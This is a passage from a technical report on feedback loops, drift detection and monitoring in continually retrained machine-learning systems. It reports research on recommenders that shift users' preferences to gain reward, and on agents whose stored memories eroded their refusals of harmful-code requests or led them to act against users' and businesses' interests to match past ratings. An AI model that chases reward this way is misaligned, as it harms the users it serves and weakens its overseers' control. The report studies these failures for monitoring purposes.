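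Flattery exploits preferences that people already have, but a system can also earn more reward by changing those preferences. Suppose a news app shows one article a day for 100 days. A reader clicks on 30% of varied articles, which gives 30 clicks. If the app shows angry political articles instead, the same reader clicks on 20% of them for the first ten days, then develops a taste for them and clicks on 60%, which gives 2 + 54 = 56 clicks. A system that maximizes the next click starts with varied news, while one that maximizes clicks over all 100 days shows the angry articles.

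*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that systems trained for long-term reward have a direct incentive to change users so that they are easier to satisfy. Rewarding long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI plans to do, can capture regret that arrives after the rating, but it also gives the system time to benefit from changing the user. There is little evidence that chatbots do this. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, but the training was unstable, so the result may not hold for better methods.

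Retraining also makes such changes hard to recognize, because clicks would go up in any of three cases. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that a recommender may have learned what its users like, the users may have changed, or the system may have taught them to behave in ways that raise its reward.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts* proposes estimating the changes before launch, using past interactions to predict how users would respond to a new recommender. It compares the predicted change with a range the designers consider safe, such as how preferences would develop without the system, and can penalize anything outside that range. The predictions worked well in simulations, but past data on real users would usually come from an earlier recommender, so it would be hard to know how their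 tastes would have developed without one. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) studies a different goal, keeping preferences from changing at all. That avoids manipulation, but a reader discovering a new interest would also count as a failure.

### Agents that learn from experience

Some newer systems learn from users' corrections instead of their approval. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion system at the Chinese technology company Tencent. The system records the code before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer has moved on, and treats whatever now fills the gap as the correct answer. Another language model trims this to a suitable length for training. The share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

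A finished piece of code provides more information than a yes or no. It also makes Composer's second hack less useful, because the training data contain an answer even when the model did not attempt one. But the method assumes that programmers fix mistakes because they are responsible for the result. If a programmer accepts a faulty suggestion without reading it, the method treats the model's error as a correct answer, which brings back the problem of training on generated data.

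Agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, can also learn by keeping a memory of past work, without any change to their parameters. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent before and after it had built up a memory of strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. With the memory, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent with the memory neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter of requests.

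Shao and colleagues also tested agents on 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, giving them invented records of past work with customer feedback. In one example, refunds had earned good ratings, so the agent offered a refund to a customer who had not asked for one. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose actions that fit past success but went against the interests of the user or the business. The researchers wrote the records to encourage such choices, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often this happens in real use. They saw similar behavior when simulated customers supplied the feedback. A release gate that runs only when the parameters change would miss this behavior, because the agent can change with every new entry in its memory.

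## How can the loop's own effect be measured?

To measure a feedback loop, an operator has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the system had acted differently. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, define feedback as exactly this difference. Write ŷ₂[ŷ₁] for the prediction a model makes about a case after publishing ŷ₁ in the previous period, and ŷ₂[∅] for the prediction it would have made if nobody had seen the first one. The feedback is

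ŷ₂[ŷ₁] − ŷ₂[∅].

The system's logs contain only the first term. An operator can estimate the second by simulating the system before launch, or by randomly changing some of its actions after launch.

### Why accuracy on the system's own records is no guide

Khritankov (2021), in *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, simulated a website that estimates house prices. Some buyers and sellers ignored the estimate and traded at the house's original price, while the others settled on a price close to the estimate. The system regularly retrained on the latest sales and tested itself on sales it had kept out of training. When most users followed the estimates closely, the share of price variation that the model explained climbed toward 100%. Keeping test data out of training did not prevent this, because the model had already influenced those prices. After several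 rounds, a simple linear model that started out less accurate overtook a more flexible one.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses a simulated recommender to show how large the hidden error can be. A recommendation raised a user's chance of clicking by 20%, and the lack of one lowered it by 20%. The first model was unbiased, but the retrained versions learned to predict the clicks. On a scale from 0 to 1, their estimates of users' real interest ended up about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other. The researchers could see this error only because they had set the users' real interest.

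More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, studies financial forecasts that lead to trades, which then move the price. In the simplest case,

outcome = μ + βA + noise,

where μ is what would have happened anyway, A is the action that the forecast triggers, and β is the effect of that action. If nobody has acted on the forecasts yet, A is zero in every record, and every value of β fits the data equally well. A live system that always acts the same way on the same inputs creates a similar problem, since no comparable case ever gets a different action.

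The model that is more accurate on past data can also be less accurate once its forecasts affect outcomes. Schmitt compares a forecaster that uses a signal at full strength with a cautious one that uses a quarter of it. On historical data, their squared errors are 0 and 0.56, leaving out unavoidable noise. If trading on a forecast pushes the price the other way by the full size of the forecast, the errors become 1 and 0.25. The cautious forecaster is more accurate once the push exceeds 60% of the forecast.

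### Simulating many retraining cycles

In a simulation, developers can run the same population with and without the system's influence, so they can observe both terms of Wager and colleagues' definition. Khritankov suggests first checking whether a loop is likely. The warning signs are that the data come from people who see the predictions, that more than half of these people may use the predictions, and that they follow the predictions closely.

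*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) treats each cycle as a step that turns one distribution of data into the next. It tracks the gaps between the model's predictions and the recorded outcomes, and gives conditions under which these gaps either shrink to zero or spread without limit. Both happened in simulations with linear models. The gaps shrank toward zero when every user copied the predictions exactly and kept growing when every user followed them very loosely, but little changed when only one user in ten followed them. Gaps that shrink to zero mean that the records have become copies of the predictions, so they are not a sign of success here.

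The same work is relevant to how long a simulation should run. If every cycle works the same way, the gaps should in theory change by a constant factor each time, so a short run would be enough to predict a long one. This held in some simulations, but in others the factor changed partway through, possibly when predictions had replaced all the original data. A simulation of only a few cycles can therefore mislead. Veprikov and colleagues tested only linear models on two artificial data sets, so more complex systems could differ further.

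Developers rarely know how people will respond. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) handles this by giving each unknown a range of values. It simulates many combinations, repeats each until the average result is stable, and then estimates which factors matter most. In a policing example, the average gap between districts' over-policing scores rose from 0.7% to 21.5%. The share of crimes that police discover outside the predicted hot spots accounted for 69% of the variation between simulations, while the size of the area around a hot spot hardly mattered. A city with limited time should therefore measure that share and could guess the size of the area.

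She and colleagues also simulated two lending policies. One maximized the bank's profit, and the other aimed for equal opportunity, meaning that applicants who would repay had the same chance of approval in both groups. The gap in approval rates grew less under the profit-maximizing policy. In another lending simulator, described in *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), equal-opportunity objectives left a fifth to a quarter of each group without any loans, and the disadvantaged group's access kept declining. The paper concludes that long-term fairness depends on measuring people's outcomes instead of the system's decisions. Both results depend on assumptions about borrowers, but testing only the first version of the system would have missed these effects.

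In the model of *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), two groups with equal advantages drift apart by chance and then come together again, while a very small advantage for one group can separate them permanently. Developers could not distinguish these cases from a single short run, so they would need many long ones. Free tools such as Google's *ML-fairness-gym* provide components for building these simulations.

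### Injecting a known error

Developers can estimate the loop gain in a simulation by planting an error of known size. They run the simulation twice with the same simulated people and random numbers, and plant the error in only one run. Suppose the error widens the gap between two groups' approval rates by 2 percentage points, and after one retraining cycle the gap is still 1.6 points wider than in the run without the error. The estimated gain is then 1.6/2 = 0.8.

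If a new 2-point error entered in every cycle, the total would reach 8.9 points after ten cycles and eventually approach 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points, using the earlier formula for repeated errors. The long-run figure is very sensitive to the estimated gain.

| Error left after one cycle | Estimated gain | Long-run total if 2 points enter every cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 points | 0.7 | 6.7 points |
| 1.6 points | 0.8 | 10 points |
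| 1.8 points | 0.9 | 20 points |
| 2.0 points | 1.0 | no limit |

If the plausible range for the remaining error is 1.4 to 1.8 points, the long-run total could be from 6.7 to 20 points. If the range reaches 2.0, the experiment gives no upper limit on the total.

The calculation also assumes that the loop is linear, meaning that each cycle passes on the same fraction of an error whatever its size. Developers can check this by following the planted error over more cycles. With a gain of 0.8, it should fall from 1.6 points to 1.28 and then 1.02. They should also try errors of different sizes, because decision thresholds can make the fraction depend on size. A small error may move only a few applicants below the cut-off, while a larger one could stop a whole group from getting loans and so persist in full.

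The simulated people must also respond as real ones would. If refused applicants give up in reality but keep applying in the simulation, the estimated gain is for a population that behaves differently from the real one. Developers can repeat the injection under several plausible assumptions about how people respond and report the whole range of gains.

### Planting small random errors in a live system

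Wager and colleagues use a similar idea in operation. The system adds a small random number, ν, to each prediction before anyone uses it, and records that number. If the next predictions tend to be higher where ν was higher, there must be feedback, because nothing else connects the two. The estimated gain is

k = Cov(next prediction, ν) / Var(ν).

The standard error of the estimated gain is roughly the natural spread of the next predictions divided by the spread of the noise and by √n, where n is the number of cases. For example, if predictions vary by 10 points and the noise by 1 point, 10,000 cases give a standard error of 0.1. If the true gain is 0.8, the estimate would then typically fall between 0.6 and 1.0, a range too wide to rule out runaway growth. A million cases would narrow the range to between 0.78 and 0.82. Adding more noise also narrows it, but *Teaching Statistics at Google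 Scale* (2015) notes that this worsens the predictions people receive.

The method does not require a theory of how the feedback arises, so it can reveal uses of a prediction that the system's developers did not know about. Wager and colleagues tested it on logs from a search-engine classifier to which they had added artificial feedback, and they recovered the approximate shape of that feedback.

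Their method also treats the model as fixed. It detects feedback that returns through a case's own data, as when a promoted web page gets more clicks. In a retraining system, noise in one applicant's score also changes the next model slightly for everyone, and comparing individual applicants misses this shared effect. An operator could instead shift the scores in a few randomly chosen regions and train a separate model for each, but this would be far more expensive.

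*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2025) tests for feedback with a much stronger intervention. The test divides cases into groups, gives every case in a group the same prediction regardless of its true class, and swaps the predictions at regular intervals. If a type of case becomes more common whenever it receives a certain prediction, the system is probably causing the change. The test can distinguish this effect from outside drift, although it gave false alarms in up to 20% of trials. A standard alarm that is triggered by rising error missed the feedback every time because the loop did not make the model less accurate.

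The test failed on credit-card data where only 0.17% of cases belonged to the rarer class. It also requires deliberately wrong predictions, which would be hard to justify in medicine or lending.

### Random holdouts

A random holdout shows what happens without the system's influence. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes one for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that involves high blood pressure. Doctors use a risk score to decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk. The hospital does not calculate the score for a randomly chosen group, and doctors treat these patients using the best practice available without it. The next version of the score is trained only on this group, to avoid learning from patients whom aspirin has protected. Training instead on patients who received a score but no aspirin would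 bring back selective labels.

An operator can also use the holdout to measure the loop's effect, by training one model on the holdout and another on the ordinary records, then comparing their predictions. In the earlier hospital example, the first model would predict a 40% risk for the flagged group and the second 20%. The difference of 20 percentage points is the loop's effect in that cycle.

A larger holdout makes the next score more accurate but leaves more people without one. If N is the number of patients, n the size of the holdout, k₁ the rate of bad outcomes without a score, and k₂(n) the rate with a score trained on n patients, the expected number of bad outcomes is

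k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

For illustration, take 100,000 patients, a rate of 3% without a score, and a rate of 0.02 + 0.4/n with one.

| Holdout size | Bad outcomes in the holdout | Bad outcomes among the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 2,196 | 2,202 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 1,980 | 2,040 |
| 20,000 | 600 | 1,602 | 2,202 |

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compare strategies by their excess harm, meaning the harm beyond what would occur with a perfect score. When true risks drift, excess harm grows at least in proportion to the population size, N, if the hospital either never updates the score or retrains it on its own results. With well-chosen holdouts and update times, it grows only as N^(2/3), so a population 1,000 times larger has about 100 times the excess harm. The proof assumes that a more accurate score always does more good, but the radiotherapy example shows that this isn't guaranteed.

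### Exploration and inverse-probability weighting

An operator can also keep the system running for everyone but randomize some of its decisions, which is called exploration. If the system logs the probability of each decision, analysts can correct for the cases it rarely chooses.

Consider the pessimistic bank again, with 1,000 applicants. It approves the 800 with high scores, and 40 of them default. The other 200 have short credit histories, and the model puts their risk of default at 30%. The bank approves each of them with a probability of 10%, which leads to 20 loans and 2 defaults. Among all approved loans, the default rate is 42/820, or 5.1%. Inverse-probability weighting counts each outcome as 1 divided by the probability of observing it:

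(40 × 1 + 2 × 10)/1,000 = 6%.

On average, this method gives the default rate the bank would have seen if it had approved everyone. Only 10% of the random loans defaulted, which is evidence the bank lacked before. But 20 loans are too few to reject the model's estimate of 30%, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. With 200 such loans and 20 defaults, the interval would run from about 6% to 15%, and the bank could reject the estimate.

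The weights make the estimate unstable when probabilities are very small. If the bank approved these applicants only 1% of the time, each default would count as 100 and move the overall estimate by 10 percentage points. This problem is extreme for language models because any particular answer has a tiny probability. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* adds that many systems do not log the probabilities of the items they did not show. It also describes an exploration experiment at the search engine Bing, which randomized the positions of its top-ranked advertisements. This was cheaper because all of these advertisements were reasonable choices, but it provided no information about advertisements that never reached the top.

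### Running an old model in parallel

A team can run a fixed older model alongside the current one without treating anyone differently. Both models receive every case, but staff act only on the current model's output. A growing difference between the two models' outputs shows how far retraining has moved the system. Khritankov also suggests monitoring a simple baseline model, whose accuracy should not improve over time. If it does, users may be starting to follow the predictions.

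This comparison cannot separate the loop's effect from outside drift, and the current system affects the records used to judge both models. In the hospital example, the old model would look worse on the new records even though it was right about untreated patients. Testing both models on a random holdout would correct this bias. The old model may not be a neutral baseline either if an earlier version influenced its training data, as with Scotland's SPARRA score.

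*MMLA* (2026) proposes a randomized comparison between an updated model and its restored earlier state. Some updates use real feedback and others use shuffled feedback. Any retraining can change a model, so the shuffled updates help show how much of the change came from the feedback's content.

### Objections to random treatment

Randomizing decisions can mean knowingly leaving some people worse off. Patients in a holdout lose the benefit of the score, and a randomly approved borrower may end up with a debt they cannot repay. A fraud office that selects cases at random will investigate people who have given it no reason for suspicion.

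Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that going without a holdout also causes harm, because everyone then gets a less accurate score. In the table above, the 2,000 people in the holdout have about 20 more bad outcomes than they would have had with the score. Cutting the holdout to 200 people would prevent most of those 20 but raise the total number of bad outcomes by 162. This is a strong argument for reducing total harm, but the people harmed by the holdout are mostly not the ones who benefit from it. The argument is easier to accept for conditions such as tooth decay than for life-threatening ones. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that where everyone must get a score, the operator has to accept a less accurate one.

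Medical trials usually require consent and real doubt about which treatment is better. There is less doubt about a score that has already proved useful, though doubt may return after several rounds of retraining on its own results.

The law can also restrict randomization. US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, and random selection is a poor reason. US police generally need reasonable suspicion to stop someone. Careful design can avoid some of these problems. A bank can use chance only to approve people it would otherwise refuse, so that every refusal still has an ordinary reason. A police force can randomize which streets it patrols without randomizing whom it stops. An operator can also limit randomization to close decisions, but it then learns little about people far from the cut-off.

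Small groups create a conflict between accuracy and fairness. A 1% holdout from 100,000 people contains 1,000 people, and a group that makes up 2% of the population contributes only about 20 of them. The operator can sample that group at a higher rate and correct for this with weights, but its members then bear more of the risk.

Effects can also spread from treated to untreated cases. Doctors who see the score for some patients may learn which signs matter and apply that knowledge to patients in the holdout. If a quarter of the high-risk patients in the hospital's holdout got the extra care anyway, their recorded risk would be 35% instead of 40%. The loop would then seem to lower recorded risk by 15 percentage points, when the real effect was 20. Assigning whole clinics to one group or the other reduces this problem but usually requires more patients.

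Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider such learning a minor concern if it lasts, because the next score should reflect how doctors now work. This reasoning is sound for an operator who wants an accurate score, but one who wants to know how much the system has changed medical practice would still underestimate the change.

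## How are drift and degradation detected in operation?

Random holdouts and planted errors show how strongly a system affects its own data, but few operators can run them all the time. In simpler everyday monitoring, software compares recent records with older ones and raises an alarm when they differ too much. What it can detect depends on which part of the data has changed and which older records the operator uses for comparison.

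### What can change

Here x stands for a case's inputs and y for its outcome. The distribution p(x) describes how common each kind of case is, p(y) how common each outcome is, and p(y | x) how likely each outcome is for a given kind of case. The table shows two different changes at a bank.

| | Borrowers with short credit histories | Their default rate | Default rate of the others | Overall default rate |
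|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| Inputs change | 40% | 10% | 5% | 7% |
| Relation changes | 20% | 15% | 5% | 7% |

The overall default rate, p(y), rises by the same amount in both cases. When only the inputs change, the model is still right about both groups, but when the relation between inputs and default changes, it underestimates the risk of borrowers with short histories. The bank can see a change in inputs as soon as applications arrive, but it sees a change in the relation only when borrowers stop paying. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) calls a change in p(x) virtual drift and a change in p(y | x) real drift, and notes that detecting real drift typically requires labels.

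Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) point out in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* that when an outcome becomes more or less common, its relation to the inputs can also change. Suppose 80% of people with flu cough, and 20% of everyone else does. If 5% of a clinic's patients have flu, a patient who coughs has a 17% chance of having it. In an outbreak where 20% have flu, the chance is 50%. The share of patients who cough also rises, from 23% to 32%, which warns the clinic before any test results arrive, though a wave of ordinary colds could cause the same rise.

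### How the main detectors work

The population stability index compares how cases divide into groups, such as income bands, at two different times. If q is a group's share in the older records and P its share in the new ones, the index is the sum over all groups of

(P − q) × ln(P/q).

Suppose the shares of three groups move from 50/30/20% to 40/30/30%. The first group contributes −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022, the second nothing, and the third 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041, so the population stability index is 0.063. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) quotes a rule of thumb that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. Under that rule, this shift would not raise an alarm.

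The customary limits ignore how many records the operator has. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) gives a correction. With n old and m new records, the operator multiplies the index by nm/(n + m) and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom fewer than there are groups. With three groups and no drift, the result exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. An index of 0.063 gives a result of 3.1 with 100 records in each sample, which could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 records in each, the same index gives 31, which is very unlikely to be. The customary limits can also be too sensitive. With ten groups and 100 records in each sample, the formula predicts that the index will exceed 0.1 more than 80% of the time even if nothing has changed.

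A two-sample test checks whether two sets of records could come from the same population. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for numbers such as income. For every income level, it compares the shares of old and new applicants who earn that much or less, and records the largest gap. If 30% of old applicants and 42% of new ones earn $30,000 or less, and no other level shows a wider gap, the result is 0.12. One way to judge this figure is to mix all the records, split them at random into two sets many times, and count how often the gap is at least as large.

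With enough data, such tests detect changes that don't matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a bank whose share of male clients moves from 50% to 50.5%. If nothing has changed, a gap this large has a 0.15% probability with 100,000 records, so the test raises an alarm. They propose instead measuring the size of the change with an index that does not depend on the number of records. They treat values above 0.1 as important. The gender example scores 0.01. The shift from 50/30/20% to 40/30/30% scores 0.15, so it would raise an alarm under this rule but not under the customary one.

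Both of these methods usually look at inputs or at the model's scores. When labels are available, an operator can follow the model's errors instead. A cumulative-sum test adds up small excesses that would look harmless one at a time:

S = max(0, previous S + current error rate − normal error rate − allowance).

Suppose the normal error rate is 10%, the allowance is 1 percentage point, and the alarm goes off when S exceeds 5 points.

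| Week | Error rate | Error rate minus 11% | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 12% | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 13% | +2 | 3 |
| 4 | 12% | +1 | 4 |
| 5 | 13% | +2 | 6 (alarm) |

The Page-Hinkley test is similar, but it replaces the fixed normal rate with the average of all errors so far. It raises an alarm when the running total climbs far enough above its lowest point. If the model gets worse slowly, the average also rises, which hides part of the decline.

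An adaptive window adjusts how far back the comparison reaches. The best-known version, ADWIN, keeps a list of recent errors and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. Suppose the list covers 2,000 predictions, with 8% errors in the first 1,500 and 18% in the last 500. Chance would rarely produce such a difference, so ADWIN raises an alarm and drops the older part. It then compares later errors with the 18% rate, so an operator who misses the alarm may not get another if errors stay at that level.

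### Baselines that move with the model

A retraining pipeline often updates its baseline along with the model, because the new model's training data seem the natural comparison. This can hide a long series of small shifts, such as 10% of all cases moving from the first group to the third in every cycle.

| Cycle | Shares of the three groups | Index against the previous cycle | Index against the launch data |
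|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 50/30/20% | – | – |
| 1 | 40/30/30% | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 30/30/40% | 0.058 | 0.241 |
| 3 | 20/30/50% | 0.063 | 0.550 |

The index never reaches the alarm threshold of 0.1 when the baseline is renewed each cycle. Measured against the frozen launch data, it passes that threshold in the second cycle, and by the third it is more than twice the limit for a substantial change. The index grows roughly with the square of the shift, so its value against the launch data is larger than the sum of the three cycle-to-cycle values.

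Accuracy can decline in the same way. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. They simulated a rule that approves an update if neither sensitivity nor specificity falls by more than 5 percentage points and at least one of them improves. Each new version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the losses alternating between the two. Every two updates therefore lowered each measure by 1.25 points, and 20 updates would lower each by 12.5. When the rule compared each candidate only with the last approved version, both measures ended well below where they started.

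If candidates are compared only with the first version, a system that has improved from 80% to 90% can still accept an update that takes it back down to 81%. Feng and colleagues recommend testing each candidate against every version approved so far. In their simulations, this limited the decline without blocking many good updates, but the method's guarantees assume that the versions' relative performance stays fairly constant over time.

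### Why a frozen reference set ages

A frozen reference set eventually stops resembling the cases that the system handles. Suppose a model is correct on 95% of cases in the first group in the table, 90% in the second and 80% in the third. It scores 90.5% on a reference set with the launch shares, but only 86% on the cases that arrive in cycle 3. The operator can correct for this by measuring accuracy in each group and weighting the results by the current shares. Reweighting doesn't help if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. For example, a set frozen before a recession may label people who would now default as good risks.

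Repeated use also makes the test set less reliable. If 50 candidate models are tested on the same set, the best score may partly reflect luck with those particular cases. An operator can keep the original set and add a new one each year, with labels that the system did not influence, for example from a random holdout. Results on the original set show how much the system has changed since its assessment, and results on the newest show how well it works now.

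For language models, a reference set can consist of fixed questions that every version answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) shows how to tell real changes from noise. Each version answers every question twice, and any difference between the two rounds is noise because the model has not changed. The method also compares two models trained on the same data from different random starting points. These results are used to calculate the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time. When the test finds no change, the method reports how large a change could still have gone undetected.

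### Waiting for labels

Labels often arrive long after the prediction. In du Pisanie and colleagues' example, a bank waits 12 months to learn how many new customers default. If it retrains every month, it will have deployed 12 newer versions before it can fully judge the first.

While they wait for outcomes, operators watch the inputs, but these are a poor substitute. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that input drift correlates only weakly with loss of performance. In a test reported in *What Changed* (2026), a detector that saw only inputs missed every change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Where outcomes arrive quickly, tracking errors directly makes more sense. *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (2025) recommends this for delivery companies that forecast demand, because they care more about whether forecasts stay accurate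 than about shifts in the data.

When people act on predictions, even labels that arrive promptly can be misleading. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that the operator must first decide which causal quantity to monitor, such as a patient's risk without extra care. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), Feng, Gossmann and colleagues developed a cumulative-sum test that uses only patients who received standard care. The test compares outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk, so it can work even though most patients who receive standard care are low-risk. It assumes either that doctors' treatment decisions depend only on recorded information, or that any bias from unrecorded information stays constant.

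If doctors trust the model too much and give nearly every high-risk patient extra treatment, hardly any of these patients are left to monitor. In simulations, the test was then slow to detect changes that mainly affected them. Retraining also delayed alarms. After a large change, the median alarm came 80 patients later than for a fixed model. After a smaller change, the alarm went off less than half the time, often because retraining had already repaired the model. Feng and colleagues also warn against using the same records for both retraining and monitoring.

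The test was then applied to past hospital records, using a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The alarm went off during the COVID-19 pandemic for a fixed version of the model, while a continually retrained version adapted and stayed well calibrated.

### Many tests and small groups

A bank that tests 40 inputs every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, can expect two false alarms each time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%. Testing each input separately in ten groups of customers raises the expected number to 20. Staff soon learn to ignore such alarms, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that false positives can also cause unnecessary retraining.

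Dividing the 5% by the number of tests makes false alarms rare but misses many real changes. Ba recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The operator sorts the tests by p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed) and compares the smallest with 1/40 of 5%, the next with 2/40 of 5%, and so on. The procedure finds the last p-value that is below its limit, then flags that test and all those before it. Suppose the four smallest are 0.0004, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.02, and the rest are larger than 0.05. The first four limits are 0.00125, 0.0025, 0.00375 and 0.005, so the procedure flags three inputs, whereas dividing 5% by 40 would have flagged only one.

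Small groups still need their own tests, even with these corrections. Suppose a model handles 5,000 cases a month with a 10% error rate, and the rate triples to 30% for a group that makes up 2% of cases. Total errors rise from about 500 to 520, which is within normal monthly variation, but errors within the group rise from 10 to 30, which is easy to detect. Averages can also hide shifts that cancel out. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe one change that raises applicants' predicted risk and another that lowers it, leaving the average the same even though the bank's customers are now quite different.

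### How well do detectors work?

Iovine and colleagues ran ten drift detectors at their default settings on 16 data sets, and none was best on every measure. ADWIN ranked highest for finding real changes and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms. Page-Hinkley raised few false alarms but reacted slowly. A detector's results also depended on the model whose errors it monitored. On one data set, the detector DDM averaged 238,456 cases between false alarms with one type of model and 1,408 with another.

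Cerqueira and colleagues planted changes in seven real data sets to test 14 drift detectors, tuning each detector on data sets other than the one used to test it. SEED and STEPD, which compare recent errors with earlier ones, did best overall. Page-Hinkley was among the worst even after tuning. A detector that used only inputs ranked first when the researchers abruptly scrambled the inputs, but its average rank was 13.1 out of 14 when they changed the labels.

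The two studies used different settings and scores, so an operator can't just choose the detector that scored best. It seems safer to replay the system's own past data with planted changes and see which detector finds them. In both studies, gradual changes were harder to detect than sudden ones, which is a concern because feedback loops often work gradually. Both studies also gave the detectors each label immediately, which a bank could not do.

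Evidence on how well monitoring works in live systems is scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine reported an evaluation in live use.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, lists drift detection as a barrier to monitoring, along with missing or late labels. The report draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants also asked how to set a performance baseline and how large a deviation should trigger action. The report does not propose thresholds, so operators still have to justify their own.

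### Choosing a response to an alarm

Many pipelines retrain automatically when they detect drift, which is risky when the system itself caused the shift. In the earlier hospital example, a drift alarm would be correct, since treatment had changed the recorded relation, but automatic retraining would produce the version that left high-risk patients untreated. In the policing example, an alarm about rising crime records in one district could lead to a retrained model that sends even more patrols there.

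Before retraining, staff can look for the cause of a shift. A field that is suddenly empty or in different units points to a data fault, and a shift that starts on the day of a release points to the new version. If the shift appears in the ordinary records but not in a random holdout, the system's own actions are the likely cause. A shift in both suggests that the outside world has changed.

| What staff find | Reasonable response |
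|---|---|
| A real but harmless shift in inputs | Keep the model and continue watching |
| A data fault | Repair the data and keep the affected records out of training |
| A new version that does worse than the old one on trusted labels | Rollback |
| A change in the outside world, confirmed by trusted labels | Retrain on recent data and test the result |
| A shift that the system caused | Keep the model if it still helps people, and retrain only on data free of its influence |
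| Possible serious harm, and no version known to be safe | Suspend the system and use a simpler rule or human staff |

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) gives a similar range of options, including escalation to someone with more authority. The urgency depends on how much harm an error would do while staff investigate. A film recommender can usually keep running, but a system that suggests drug doses may have to stop first, if staff can do the work without it.

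Rollback is quick, but the older version may be out of date or have the same fault. Restoring the old parameters also leaves the bad records in the training data, so staff need to remove them to keep the next retraining from bringing the fault back. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter from a course on secure AI, notes that incremental updates can accumulate biases and make a model forget earlier tasks. Staff may therefore also need to retrain from scratch.

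Waiting for more labels can also be better than retraining immediately. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) tested software that decides whether to update a model or wait when labels arrive late. A cautious policy did better than common retraining rules, including a fixed schedule with the same number of updates. However, the software could not roll back a bad version or suspend the system.

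Operators need to decide how they will respond to an anomaly before monitoring finds one. Participants in NIST's workshops said it was often unclear what the plan was after that point. NIST's *Manage*, part of an AI risk guide that the agency is now revising, recommends planning responses in advance and considering what extra resources self-updating systems need.

### What to log for each version

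Staff can carry out these checks only if they can reconstruct what each version learned and did. For every version, the log should identify:

- the version it started from, the program code, the settings and the random seed
- the exact training records, when they were collected, and whether each label came from a person, a measured outcome or a model
- the results on every reference set, overall and by group
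- the baselines and alarm limits in force
- when the version went into use and when it was withdrawn, and who or what approved each step.

Each decision needs its own log entry with the model version, inputs, output, decision threshold and action taken. If the system randomizes some decisions, the entry should also include the probability of the chosen action. The operator should add the outcome and its date when the outcome arrives. An operator that rents a model from another company may not know when the model changes. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing such models, records the model's identifier and snapshot date with every request so that analysts can estimate how much of a change in the answers came from a new version.

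Suppose a customer complains about a loan refusal from eight months ago. The bank looks up which version of the model made the decision and runs the same application through stored versions to find where the fault began. If the fault persisted once it appeared, the bank can test the middle version of those remaining and rule out half of them each time, so 64 versions take six tests. The bank then compares the training records of the first faulty version with those of the one before it.

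Such a search fails if the records are incomplete or scattered. Rao and colleagues report that systems spread over many machines often have fragmented logs, and that monitoring can threaten people's privacy. A log detailed enough to replay a loan decision contains the applicant's financial history, so the operator has to limit who can read it and how long it is kept.

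## Where should people intervene, and how well does it work?

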